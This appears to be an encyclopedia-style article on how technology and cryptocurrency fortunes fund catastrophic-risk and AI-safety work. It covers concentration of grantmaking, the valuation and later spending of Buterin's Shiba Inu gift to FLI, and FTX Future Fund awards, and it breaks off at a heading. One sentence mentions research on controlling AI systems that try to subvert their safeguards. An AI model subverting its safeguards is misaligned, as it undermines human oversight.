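# Cryptocurrency and technology fortunes as funding for catastrophic-risk work

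## Who pays for catastrophic-risk work, and where their wealth came from

Catastrophic-risk work is research, advocacy and projects meant to reduce the chance of human extinction or global disaster. It usually concerns engineered pandemics, nuclear war and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Small charities and university institutes do much of this work and depend on gifts, mostly from a handful of rich people. Nearly all of these donors made their money from shares in technology companies or from cryptocurrency, which consists of digital tokens recorded on a shared ledger and traded at a market price. One of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, had many promised gifts still unpaid when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022.

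Much of the money comes through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and it first favoured cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries. Part of the movement later turned to the risk of extinction because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the figure grows enormously if one also counts everybody who might be born later. Many people in the field don't rely on counting future people, since anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone within twenty years already has reason enough to act.

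### Foundations, donor-advised funds and regranting

The organisation that signs a grant letter is often not the source of the money, which makes it hard to work out who pays for what. The oldest vehicle is the foundation, a charity that makes grants from money or shares given by one person or family. The biggest in this field is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna from Stanford's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS). A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), finds the grantees and recommends the sums.

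A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money once it arrives. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, which the sponsor nearly always makes. Public filings then list the grants under the sponsor's name. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page compiled from US tax filings, lists Good Ventures as the Center for AI Safety's largest funder, with $9.2 million of the $13.0 million recorded for 2023 and 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, is second with $2.5 million, but the filings don't show whose money that was.

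In a regranting programme, a funder gives budgets to individuals, who pick grantees on their own judgement. The funding platform Manifund has run one for AI safety every year since 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* cites the research group Timaeus as a success: four people gave it its first $143,000 in August 2023, and it later merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example while raising money, so it is presumably a best case.

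### The donors and their assets

Elon Musk made his first fortune at PayPal and later ones at Tesla and SpaceX. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicist Max Tegmark and three others had started the year before. The gift followed an FLI conference in Puerto Rico. In its notice of the gift, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge said that Tallinn had paid for the conference and that Musk was already one of the centre's advisers (CSER, 2015).

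FLI used the money to fund research proposals on AI risk. The field was then so small that this was the first formal call for such proposals, according to Open Philanthropy. Nearly 300 applicants competed for about $6 million. Musk had required FLI to pay out $2 million a year for three years, but some of the good proposals lasted only one or two years, so FLI could not have spent its whole budget. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which solved this problem and brought the number of funded projects to 37. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the applications for Open Philanthropy.

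Moskovitz started Facebook with his Harvard roommate Mark Zuckerberg and left in 2008 to found Asana, which sells project-management software. Asana went public in September 2020 (Stratechery, *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*), so he has held large blocks of shares in two listed companies. He and Tuna came to philanthropy through the philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. They set up Good Ventures in 2011 and partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy became independent of that partnership in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Through 2023, only about 12% of its grants went to AI.

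Tallinn wrote software for the file-sharing service Kazaa and then for Skype. He invested his Skype money in start-ups, including the AI company DeepMind, through which he began to worry about AI. Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn by then kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He also donated cryptocurrency directly, because selling it first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. He co-founded CSER and FLI. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which appoints part-time "Recommenders" to judge applications; there were twelve in 2025. In 2020 he promised to fund a minimum amount of grants every year for five years, tied to the price of ether, the token of the Ethereum network. For 2024 the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price of $2,100, or $42 million. Tallinn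 reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that the actual figure was $51 million.

Ben Delo co-founded BitMEX, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, and became one of the first donors outside Good Ventures to fund grants alongside Open Philanthropy. In 2020 he contributed about $1.5 million of a $7.7 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on the theory of AI alignment. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to maintain anti-money-laundering controls at BitMEX, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

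Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) Shiba Inu tokens in 2021, a gift that made him its "largest donor by far", according to its *Finances* page. FLI treats part of the gift as an endowment, a sum invested to pay for work over many years. In 2025 it did little fundraising and spent $46.2 million, drawing on those reserves to cover the shortfall.

Bankman-Fried's rise was the fastest. He founded FTX in 2019 and three years later signed the Giving Pledge, a legally non-binding public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Forbes valued his fortune at $21 billion at the time (Wang, 2022, *Giant crypto exchange founder Sam Bankman-Fried promises to give away most of…*). He funded catastrophic-risk work mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and had shut down by the end of the year.

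| Donor | Source of wealth | Main vehicle | Approximate sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | PayPal, then Tesla and SpaceX | Future of Life Institute | $10 million, given in 2015 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook and Asana shares | Good Ventures, advised by Coefficient Giving | Over $5 billion to all causes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, then mostly cryptocurrency | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $51 million in 2024 |
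| Ben Delo | Stake in BitMEX | Grants made jointly with Open Philanthropy | About $1.5 million to one institute in 2020; total unpublished |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ether and other tokens | Direct gift to the Future of Life Institute | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the quoted price in 2021 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX and related tokens | FTX Future Fund | Over $100 million in awards announced in 2022, not all paid |

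These sums are not comparable. The Moskovitz and Tuna figure covers every cause they support, including global health. Buterin's is a nominal value, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the latest quoted price. Bankman-Fried's counts awards, which are decisions to give money.

### Why the field came to depend on them

Few others were funding this work. In 2017 the world spent roughly $9 million on AI safety, less than Musk's single gift two years earlier, though FLI spread that gift over several years. In a field that small, one interested billionaire can easily become the main funder. Older foundations did support work on nuclear weapons, but the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Governments have since started to contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, partly from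 private backers, and two US agencies are offering university teams awards of about $1.5 million each. Some charities refuse public money, including FLI, which also refuses donations from AI companies.

Philanthropy as a whole has not filled the gap either. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists worldwide spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security.

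Effective altruism also produced its own donors through earning to give, the practice of taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The argument for it is that if a graduate turns down a charity job, somebody nearly as good will probably take it, whereas a trader who gives away half of a large income can pay for several charity jobs that would not otherwise exist. The careers charity 80,000 Hours promoted the idea from 2011, though by 2015 it was advising that only a small proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, suggested the idea to Bankman-Fried when he was a student at MIT. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and then moved into cryptocurrency.

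The same logic favours risky ventures over safe ones. Suppose someone can choose between a certain $500 million and a one-in-ten chance of $10 billion. For personal spending, almost anybody would take the certain sum, because a second billion buys little extra comfort. A donor who believes that each further dollar does about as much good as the last should prefer the gamble, whose expected value is $1 billion. But that belief is doubtful for a field like AI safety, which could absorb only tens of millions of dollars a year at the time. The calculation also leaves out the harm done if the gamble fails and charities that have already hired staff in expectation of the money collapse.

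The donors also shared the field's concerns before they began funding it. Tallinn and Musk had invested in DeepMind, and both helped CSER in its early days. Moskovitz and Tuna came to the field through Singer and GiveWell. Professional fundraisers persuaded none of them, and newly persuaded donors are still scarce. An earlier 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, remarked that all the big funders except the new OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time, and that AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new converts. Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency founder, did seem likely to become a new donor. His Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money appears never to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

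### How concentrated the money is

Concentration here means the share of a field's yearly money that comes from its largest one, two or five sources. The current edition of the bulletin, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, allows a rough calculation for AI safety. It lists thirteen grantmakers, with what each gave in 2025 and what each expects to give in 2026. Adding up the rows produces these shares:

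| | 2025 | 2026, expected | 2026 without the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest source | 72% | 54% | 62% |
| Largest two | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| Largest five | 97% | 89% | 91% |
| Total counted | $566 million | $1,852 million | $1,602 million |

Coefficient Giving is the largest source in every column, with $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, is second in 2025 with $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is second in 2026 with an expected $250 million.

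The 2025 column is the more reliable of the two. Its $409 million comes from Coefficient's public grants lists and combines a fund for AI ($324 million) with one for catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). Leaving out the broader fund lowers the top share to 67%, as does adding FLI, which the bulletin omits from its table, at its full 2025 expenditure. However, the public lists omit some of Coefficient's grants, and including them would raise the share. A top share of about 70% seems reasonable. The five-source figure is less informative than it appears because only eight of the thirteen rows show any money for 2025.

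Most of the 2026 figures are planned amounts, which is why the table has a third column. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. The drop from 72% to 54% may be real, but about half of it depends on the OpenAI Foundation paying out the full $250 million, and that foundation's wealth is itself a block of shares in one AI company.

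The rows also overlap. SFF's main 2026 round recommended $63 million, of which Moskovitz is paying $29 million. This is the first time the fund has run a round for anyone besides Tallinn. Moskovitz is also putting about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant-recommending platform. Crediting him with both raises the top share for 2026 from 54% to about 56%. The change is small because so much of the total was already his. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, Muehlhauser (2026) expected Good Ventures alone to provide the $1 billion, and the other donors Coefficient advises to add more.

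These percentages exclude what AI companies pay their own safety staff, nearly all public money, and donations from the many small donors. Manifund's grants database, which *Announcing Trace* introduced in August 2026, had recorded more than 800 funders of AI safety by November, though most of the money could still come from one of them. The database uses estimates where amounts have not been published.

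There seems to be no comparable tally for biosecurity, and any percentage would depend heavily on what was counted. Governments spend billions on biodefence, so any private donor's share of the total would be negligible. Among funders of charities working on the worst pandemics, people in the field generally consider Coefficient the largest by a wide margin. SFF is a minor funder. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted the 89 organisations in that year's round, found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% (about $2.4 million) to biosecurity.

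Funding for catastrophic-risk work as a whole is even harder to measure, and any single figure for it is a guess. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a compilation of grants across effective altruism, at first appeared to show that funding for risks other than AI had held steady. A reader objected that several well-known institutes outside AI, including CSER, had shrunk. The compiler replied that this part of the analysis used only Open Philanthropy's grants. Another comment suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of the organization's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

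### Whether concentration is a weakness

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He thinks the test should be whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter if the current one left, not how many grantmakers there are. For many Coefficient grantees, he argues, no other funder could. An organisation's survival can then depend on one programme officer's judgement, made under uncertainty. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He runs a small fund and an advisory firm for major donors, and acknowledges that he would gain if donors spread their money more widely.

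Some of his complaints concern judgement. Any team of grantmakers has blind spots, and smaller funders tend to follow the largest, so its mistakes spread. Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to act on its own view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for such work. Other gaps come from policy or law. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, listed work that Open Philanthropy was funding only partly or not at all. The list included political campaigns, which foundations may not pay for, and more than twenty think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem under American influence. Coefficient likewise says that money from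 Good Ventures can be a handicap for conservative groups in Washington.

Capacity is another problem. A single organisation is unlikely to be good at judging both a $100,000 seed grant and a $100 million one, and small applicants can run out of money while they wait. Muehlhauser's post offers an insider's evidence of this. He expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that an unfilled position usually leaves millions unspent for another year. A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF found this baffling and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million at once. Muehlhauser gave two reasons, both symptoms of what Lewars describes: some groups hold out for other donors because they don't want to depend on Coefficient, and his team lacks the staff to re-examine every grantee every few months.

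Another risk is that the one large donor, Coefficient, fails. Lewars recalls how much damage the collapse of FTX did, although its foundation supplied only a small fraction of the movement's money. He does not suggest any misconduct at Coefficient, but a fall in the value of two companies' shares, or a change of mind by one couple, would be enough to make it fail.

Lewars lists several drawbacks of splitting the money among more funders: rival organisations may poach the few experienced grantmakers, decisions may be weaker at first, and two funders may pay for the same thing by mistake. The objection he takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can get funded even if only the most optimistic of them approves it. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the project, it gets funded 10% of the time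 with one funder, 41% with five, and 79% with fifteen. Lewars replies that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders, but the chance is already high with five. His better reply is that funders who consult each other before acting largely avoid the problem.

By the same calculation, having more funders also makes a good project more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly turning it down, five funders deciding independently would all do so only about once in 400 times. The case for more funders is therefore stronger where the typical error is a missed opportunity, as with small research grants, and weaker where a bad project could do lasting harm. In practice, funders who hire from the same circle tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them does less to raise the chance of funding for both good and bad projects.

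Defenders of the existing donors argue that little of the field would exist without those donors. In comments on Tallinn's account of his 2024 giving, one reader credits him with perhaps a majority of the good attempts to avert disaster, and another says that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got started in significant part thanks to him. Coefficient points to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards, and to training courses that have taken in more than 4,500 people. These claims come from grateful grantees and the funder itself, so they carry less weight than independent assessments would. Open Philanthropy made a more careful claim in 2015 about its grant to FLI's round. It thought that the extra projects would very probably have got nothing from that round without the grant, but that some would have found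 money elsewhere.

Even with the discount, the reply looks right about the past. For the first several years no other funder offered money on a similar scale, so insisting on ten equal donors would have meant waiting for donors who did not exist. The reply is a weaker defence of keeping funding concentrated now, and few people use it that way. Lewars does not want Coefficient to shrink. Coefficient argues for more funders, says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income from any single source, and has sometimes matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to help grantees achieve that. Tallinn has tried to push applicants to raise money more widely, because requests to SFF had outgrown its budget.

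A longer list of funders does not always mean more independence. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from what it called a diverse group. That group includes Coefficient, SFF, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Coefficient also supports. The money behind these three funders came from two men, one with a fortune in technology shares and the other with most of his in cryptocurrency. SFF does have a safeguard against one person's blind spots, since its 2026 main round had twelve Recommenders working in three separate tracks.

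## What the Shiba Inu donation to the Future of Life Institute was worth

When Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency tokens in 2021, he expected the institute to sell them for $10 million to $25 million. FLI's tax return valued the gift at about $666 million. The institute seems to have ended up with roughly $500 million, most of which it moved to other charities within two years.

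### Half the supply, sent unasked

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a token whose price depends on jokes and online attention, with no business behind it. Someone using the name Ryoshi created it on the Ethereum network in August 2020 and sent half of all the tokens to Buterin. Buterin had not asked for them, but anyone can send tokens to a public Ethereum address, and the owner cannot refuse them. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, quoted Ryoshi's prediction that the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) calls the transfer a marketing tactic. The transfer took half the supply off the market and tied the coin to Ethereum's best-known founder, but it also meant that he could crash the price by selling.

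In May 2021, during a boom in dog-themed coins, Buterin began getting rid of his. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) summarises his later account, in which he sold some for ether and divided other tokens between two charities. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a timeline on the EA Forum, lists 13,292 ether for GiveWell and 1,050 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) among that month's gifts. Ether was then worth about $3,600, so GiveWell received about $48 million and MIRI nearly $4 million. These gifts were easy to value because ether had a large and active market.

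The Shiba Inu gifts were hard to value. On 12 May Buterin announced that he had sent over 50 trillion of the tokens, along with other meme coins, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund (CryptoRelief). Press reports put the total at $1.2 billion. FLI received its tokens the same month.

Shiba Inu's price dropped 33% after the Covid gift, which took nearly $4 billion off the coin's market value. Two other coins in the same gift, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, lost 44% and 57%. Ether fell 10% that day, so some of the drop probably had nothing to do with Buterin. The rest happened before the fund had sold its new tokens. Traders knew that a huge block now belonged to a charity that needed cash for oxygen and medical supplies, so they sold their own coins before the charity could sell.

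### Why a quoted price is a poor guide

The $1.2 billion was a nominal value. The realised value is the money a holder gets by selling. For a large block, it depends on market depth, which is how much one can sell before the sale pushes the price down. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market for Shiba Inu was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly.

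Much of the trade in new tokens takes place in automated pools, where the effect is easy to calculate. A pool holds tokens on one side and money on the other, and anyone may swap one for the other. In the commonest design, the constant-product pool, software sets the price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of money is the same before and after each trade. Suppose the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, so that the quoted price is *y/x*. Ignoring fees, a seller who puts in *a* tokens takes out *b* dollars, where

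(*x* + *a*)(*y* − *b*) = *xy*, and therefore *b* = *ya* / (*x* + *a*).

Now suppose the pool has $50 million in cash and tokens worth another $50 million, and a charity wants to sell tokens quoted at $600 million, twelve times as many as the pool holds. After the sale the pool has thirteen times its original number of tokens, so it must have one thirteenth of its original cash, about $4 million. The charity gets the other $46 million or so, an average of one thirteenth of the quoted price, and the price falls to 1/169 of where it began. Even a much larger sale could not have raised more than $50 million, because that was all the cash in the pool. Selling just $5.6 million worth of tokens would have cost the seller a tenth of their quoted value.

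Buterin hurried to send the tokens because he thought Shiba Inu would fall a hundredfold within days, according to a statement quoted by AMBCrypto. Such a fall would have reduced the donation from $666 million to less than $7 million, which helps explain his low expectations.

A charity can raise more by selling in small pieces. After each sale, the pool's price is lower than the price on other exchanges, so traders buy from the pool until the gap closes, and their money refills the pool. If the pool refills completely between sales, dividing the $600 million block into *n* equal parts raises 600 / (1 + 12/*n*) million dollars. But the price of the unsold coins can change while the charity waits. The table assumes one sale a day and a price that typically moves up or down 10% a day, which is fairly low volatility for a meme coin.

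| Daily sales | Raised if the quoted price holds | Typical error from price swings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $46 million | none |
| 12 | $300 million | ± $55 million |
| 60 | $500 million | ± $220 million |
| 120 | $545 million | ± $340 million |

Most of the benefit of spreading out the sale comes early. Extending it from 60 days to 120 raises another $45 million on average but adds $120 million to the typical error. The model also rests on an assumption that favors the charity, which is that buyers return at the old price every morning. Ethereum's ledger is public, so buyers could see how many tokens the charity had left and might well have offered less.

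Selling through several exchanges also raises more money. Selling the whole block on the first day across five pools of the same size would have raised about $176 million. A charity can also sell privately to a trading firm, which buys a large block at a discount and resells it at its own risk. A charity with salaries to pay may reasonably prefer a guaranteed $350 million to an average of $500 million that could easily turn out to be $280 million.

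CryptoRelief sold its Shiba Inu through the trading firm Wintermute for about $463.9 million, according to *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*. That was nearly 40% of the reported $1.2 billion and far more than any quick sale would have raised. All the money came from people buying meme coins, many of them small investors. Punit Agarwal, a member of the fund, said publicly that it was looking for ways to use the gift without harming them.

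### What the institute received

The gift to FLI is usually valued at $665.8 million, as in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a critical watchdog. The figure comes from FLI's 2021 tax return. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* reproduces the return, which lists noncash gifts of $665,882,523. That line covers every donor, but FLI raised less than half a million dollars in all of 2020, so nearly all of the sum must be Buterin's. It is a nominal value, based on prices when the tokens arrived.

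MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) reports that Buterin wrote in March 2026 that FLI had cashed out about $500 million. The article about CryptoRelief's sale calls the claim about FLI inaccurate and attributes the sale to CryptoRelief alone. The tax returns support Buterin. FLI's assets grew from $2.4 million at the start of 2021 to $537.2 million at the end, and no other donor could account for the difference. Each charity apparently received a block of tokens and sold it for roughly half a billion dollars.

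FLI probably received about $418 million for the tokens it had sold by the end of 2021, or 77% of their original valuation. Its balance sheet at that date listed $123.9 million under "other assets", separate from its cash and securities. These were probably tokens it had not yet sold. If so, the tokens it had sold were originally valued at $542 million, and subtracting the $123.6 million loss on asset sales shown in the return leaves about $418 million. The $413 million in cash and securities on the same balance sheet is close to this estimate.

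FLI got rid of the remaining tokens in 2022. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* lists its digital assets at only $28,400 by that December. The 2022 tax return, available on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, shows a further $90.0 million loss on asset sales. The last batch raised about $34 million if all of that loss was on tokens, or about $124 million if none of it was. The total raised is therefore between $450 million and $540 million, with Buterin's figure near the middle.

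In hindsight, FLI sold too early. Shiba Inu reached its record price in October 2021, months after FLI had begun selling, and anyone who held until then did far better. But FLI could not have known this in May, and because the gift made up almost all of its wealth, it had good reason to take the first few hundred million dollars it could get.

FLI still faced investment risk after selling the tokens, because it put much of the money into other investments. In 2022, a bad year for markets, it reported $150.8 million of investment losses, more than a quarter of what it had owned in January. That figure probably includes the loss on the last tokens, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the $500 million.

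### Where the money went

In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants programme, funded by Buterin's gift and spread over several years. It included AI safety fellowships, named after him, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Spending was modest at first. In 2021 FLI granted $13.4 million to three organisations: $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation, founded by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and $120,000 to a third for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act.

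Then, in 2022, FLI gave away most of what it had.

| Year | Gifts received | Spent or granted | Assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.2 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $6.3 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $5.7 million |

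The largest known recipient in 2022 was a new charity, the Lightcone Foundation. FLI set it up with $162.6 million, the largest grant in Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings. All four of Lightcone's directors, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, also sat on FLI's board. According to the copy of its tax return on Siviq, Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of the year, nearly all of it in listed securities, with small amounts in private companies and hedge funds.

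Another $25.0 million went to the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation that helps start new projects. Cause IQ lists the foundation's 2022 income as the same amount. This grant is separate from the $25 million research programme.

Some of the money also went into donor-advised funds. According to Lightcone's return, its $10 million grant to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 set up such a fund, and Lightcone "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. FLI gave the same foundation the same amount a year earlier for an almost identical stated purpose, so that grant probably worked the same way.

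About $185 million of FLI's 2022 grants is harder to trace. FLI's grants that year totaled $372.7 million, and only half of that went to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora's list has no other grant nearly large enough to account for the rest, but it names only recipients in the United States. American tax returns generally report foreign grants by region, without naming the recipient, so much of the untraced money may have gone abroad.

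Since 2023 the money has been returning to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, which match the gifts of investments recorded for 2023 and 2024 in FLI's *Audited Financial Statements*. In 2025 the transfer was $45.2 million, or 99% of FLI's revenue, according to FLI's *Financial Statements*, and all other donors together gave about $37,000.

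FLI's own balance sheet is therefore a misleading guide to its finances. Its $5.7 million in assets at the end of 2025 would have covered about six weeks of spending at that year's rate. Lightcone holds the reserve, which was $174.4 million in its latest listed return, apparently for 2024. FLI drew about a quarter of that in 2025. If FLI kept drawing the same amount each year, and Lightcone earned no investment returns and made no other grants, the money would run out around the end of 2028.

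On an earlier version of its finances page, the Future of Life Institute attributed the gap between its 2024 income and spending to "our endowment". The current version refers to "funds functioning as an endowment", which is more accurate because a board that chooses to set money aside can usually decide to spend it faster. Lightcone reported on its 2022 return that it held no endowment funds.

### What "unconditional" meant

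The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin's gift "unconditional", and its accounts are consistent with that. In American nonprofit accounting, a charity earns a conditional gift only by meeting some requirement, such as raising matching money. A restricted gift belongs to the charity but comes with limits on how or when the charity may spend it. FLI classified all $537 million of its net assets as free of donor restrictions in its 2021 return, so its directors could spend the money on anything within its charitable purposes and tax-law limits on lobbying and campaigning.

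In 2021 FLI had shown Buterin a roadmap covering existential risks broadly, according to MEXC's reports of his March 2026 post. He objected that the institute had since turned to cultural and political action, and he distanced himself from that strategy. He worried most about where political enforcement could lead. For instance, rules meant to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons might eventually become a ban on open-source AI. He prefers to fund openly available technology that helps defenders, such as secure computer hardware and early detection of pandemics. He also praised some of FLI's recent work.

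FLI's accounts partly support Buterin's complaint. Its spending on marketing and communications was just under $1 million in 2023, $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. The share of the budget spent on this rose less steeply, from 6% to 13%, because the whole budget grew quickly. Lobbying fees were $277,827 in 2024, under 2% of that year's spending, according to the copy of FLI's return on Siviq. FLI's best-paid contractor that year was Mithril Security, which received $1.45 million for research on securing computer hardware, the kind of work he favours. The same return lists grants for research on the consequences of nuclear war.

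These figures could understate the shift. Grants made up $26.7 million of the $46.2 million that FLI spent in 2025, and the audited accounts don't break them down by recipient. A grant to a campaigning organisation would appear there as a charitable grant, not as advocacy. Lobbying fees also exclude the pay of employees who work on policy. Buterin seems right about the direction of the shift, but the accounts alone don't show how far FLI has gone.

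The institute, led by Aguirre as executive director, defends its freedom to choose that direction. It says that the gift guarantees its independence, that Buterin has no formal or informal part in its decisions, and that its five-member board keeps its policies in line with its mission. There is also a practical case for this freedom, since AI changed so much between 2021 and 2026 that a charity tied to a 2021 roadmap might have had to keep funding projects that no longer made sense. Donors are not always better judges of a field than the people who work in it, and a donor with a large fortune in technology may have a personal stake in how governments regulate it.

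Legal freedom doesn't fully answer the complaint, though. If a charity shows a donor a plan, receives money partly because of it and then does something else, the donor can fairly say that it misled him, or at least that it owes him an explanation. The strength of that complaint depends on how specific the plan was and why FLI changed course. A general map of existential risks leaves room for political work, especially if FLI came to believe that technical research would be too slow. The complaint would be much stronger if FLI had promised to stay out of politics, but Buterin does not appear to have accused it of breaking such a promise.

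Buterin could have restricted how the gift was used in 2021, for example by limiting the money to research. He probably didn't because he was in a hurry and thought the gift would be small. Few donors would negotiate detailed terms for a $10 million gift while expecting the token's price to collapse within days. The unrestricted gift turned out to be worth twenty to fifty times what he expected.

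In the same month, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI 3,001 tokens of MakerDAO, a project that issues a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar. MIRI announced that it had sold the tokens for $15,592,829, so it no longer bore the risk of their price falling. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million becoming available in 2025.

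The yearly limit kept MIRI from spending everything during a boom and gave it some income it could count on for at least four years. The drawback was that MIRI could not have spent the whole sum at once, even if it had come to believe that the next two years mattered most. This was probably a minor drawback for a gift of this size. A similar schedule for FLI's $500 million would have ruled out the transfers of 2022, although FLI could still have invested the money and lost some of it.

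However, a limit on timing would not have addressed Buterin's actual objection. MIRI turned from technical research towards policy and public communication around the start of 2024, while the MakerDAO restriction was still in force, and the announced terms did not prevent this. To keep a charity on a particular kind of work, a donor has to restrict the purpose of the gift or give the money in stages and decide each time whether to continue. Giving a meme coin in stages would have left Buterin holding tokens he expected to become worthless.

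## What the FTX Future Fund promised, awarded and paid

The Future of Life Institute had tokens it could sell, but many grantees of the FTX Future Fund had been approved for money they had not yet received when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange failed in November 2022. The fund had said it might give away up to $1 billion that year. It awarded at least $160 million and probably paid out between $60 million and $100 million.

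### From an announcement to money in the bank

Funders often begin by announcing how much they intend to give in total, without committing money to any particular grantee. Later they make awards, choosing each grantee and amount. The funder and grantee then sign an agreement that sets out what the money is for, when it will arrive and what the grantee must do to keep it. Payment comes last, often in yearly instalments. Press coverage and funders' websites mostly report announcements and awards, but a charity can pay salaries only from money it has received.

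At its launch in late February 2022, the FTX Future Fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. The higher figure was its staff's estimate of what they could hand out if enough good projects turned up. The four staff members at the time were Nick Beckstead, the chief executive; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and William MacAskill, the philosopher who had suggested to Bankman-Fried that he earn to give.

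Some awards also fell through before anyone signed. The fund offered $485,000 to the research organisation MITRE in May for work on bioweapons, and $7.5 million in July to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Both turned the money down and neither would say why, according to Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. MITRE had to ask the fund to take the grant off its website. Another listed award, $470,000 for the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, was on the site on 31 August and later disappeared, which prompted a question on the EA Forum.

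### How the fund chose its grantees

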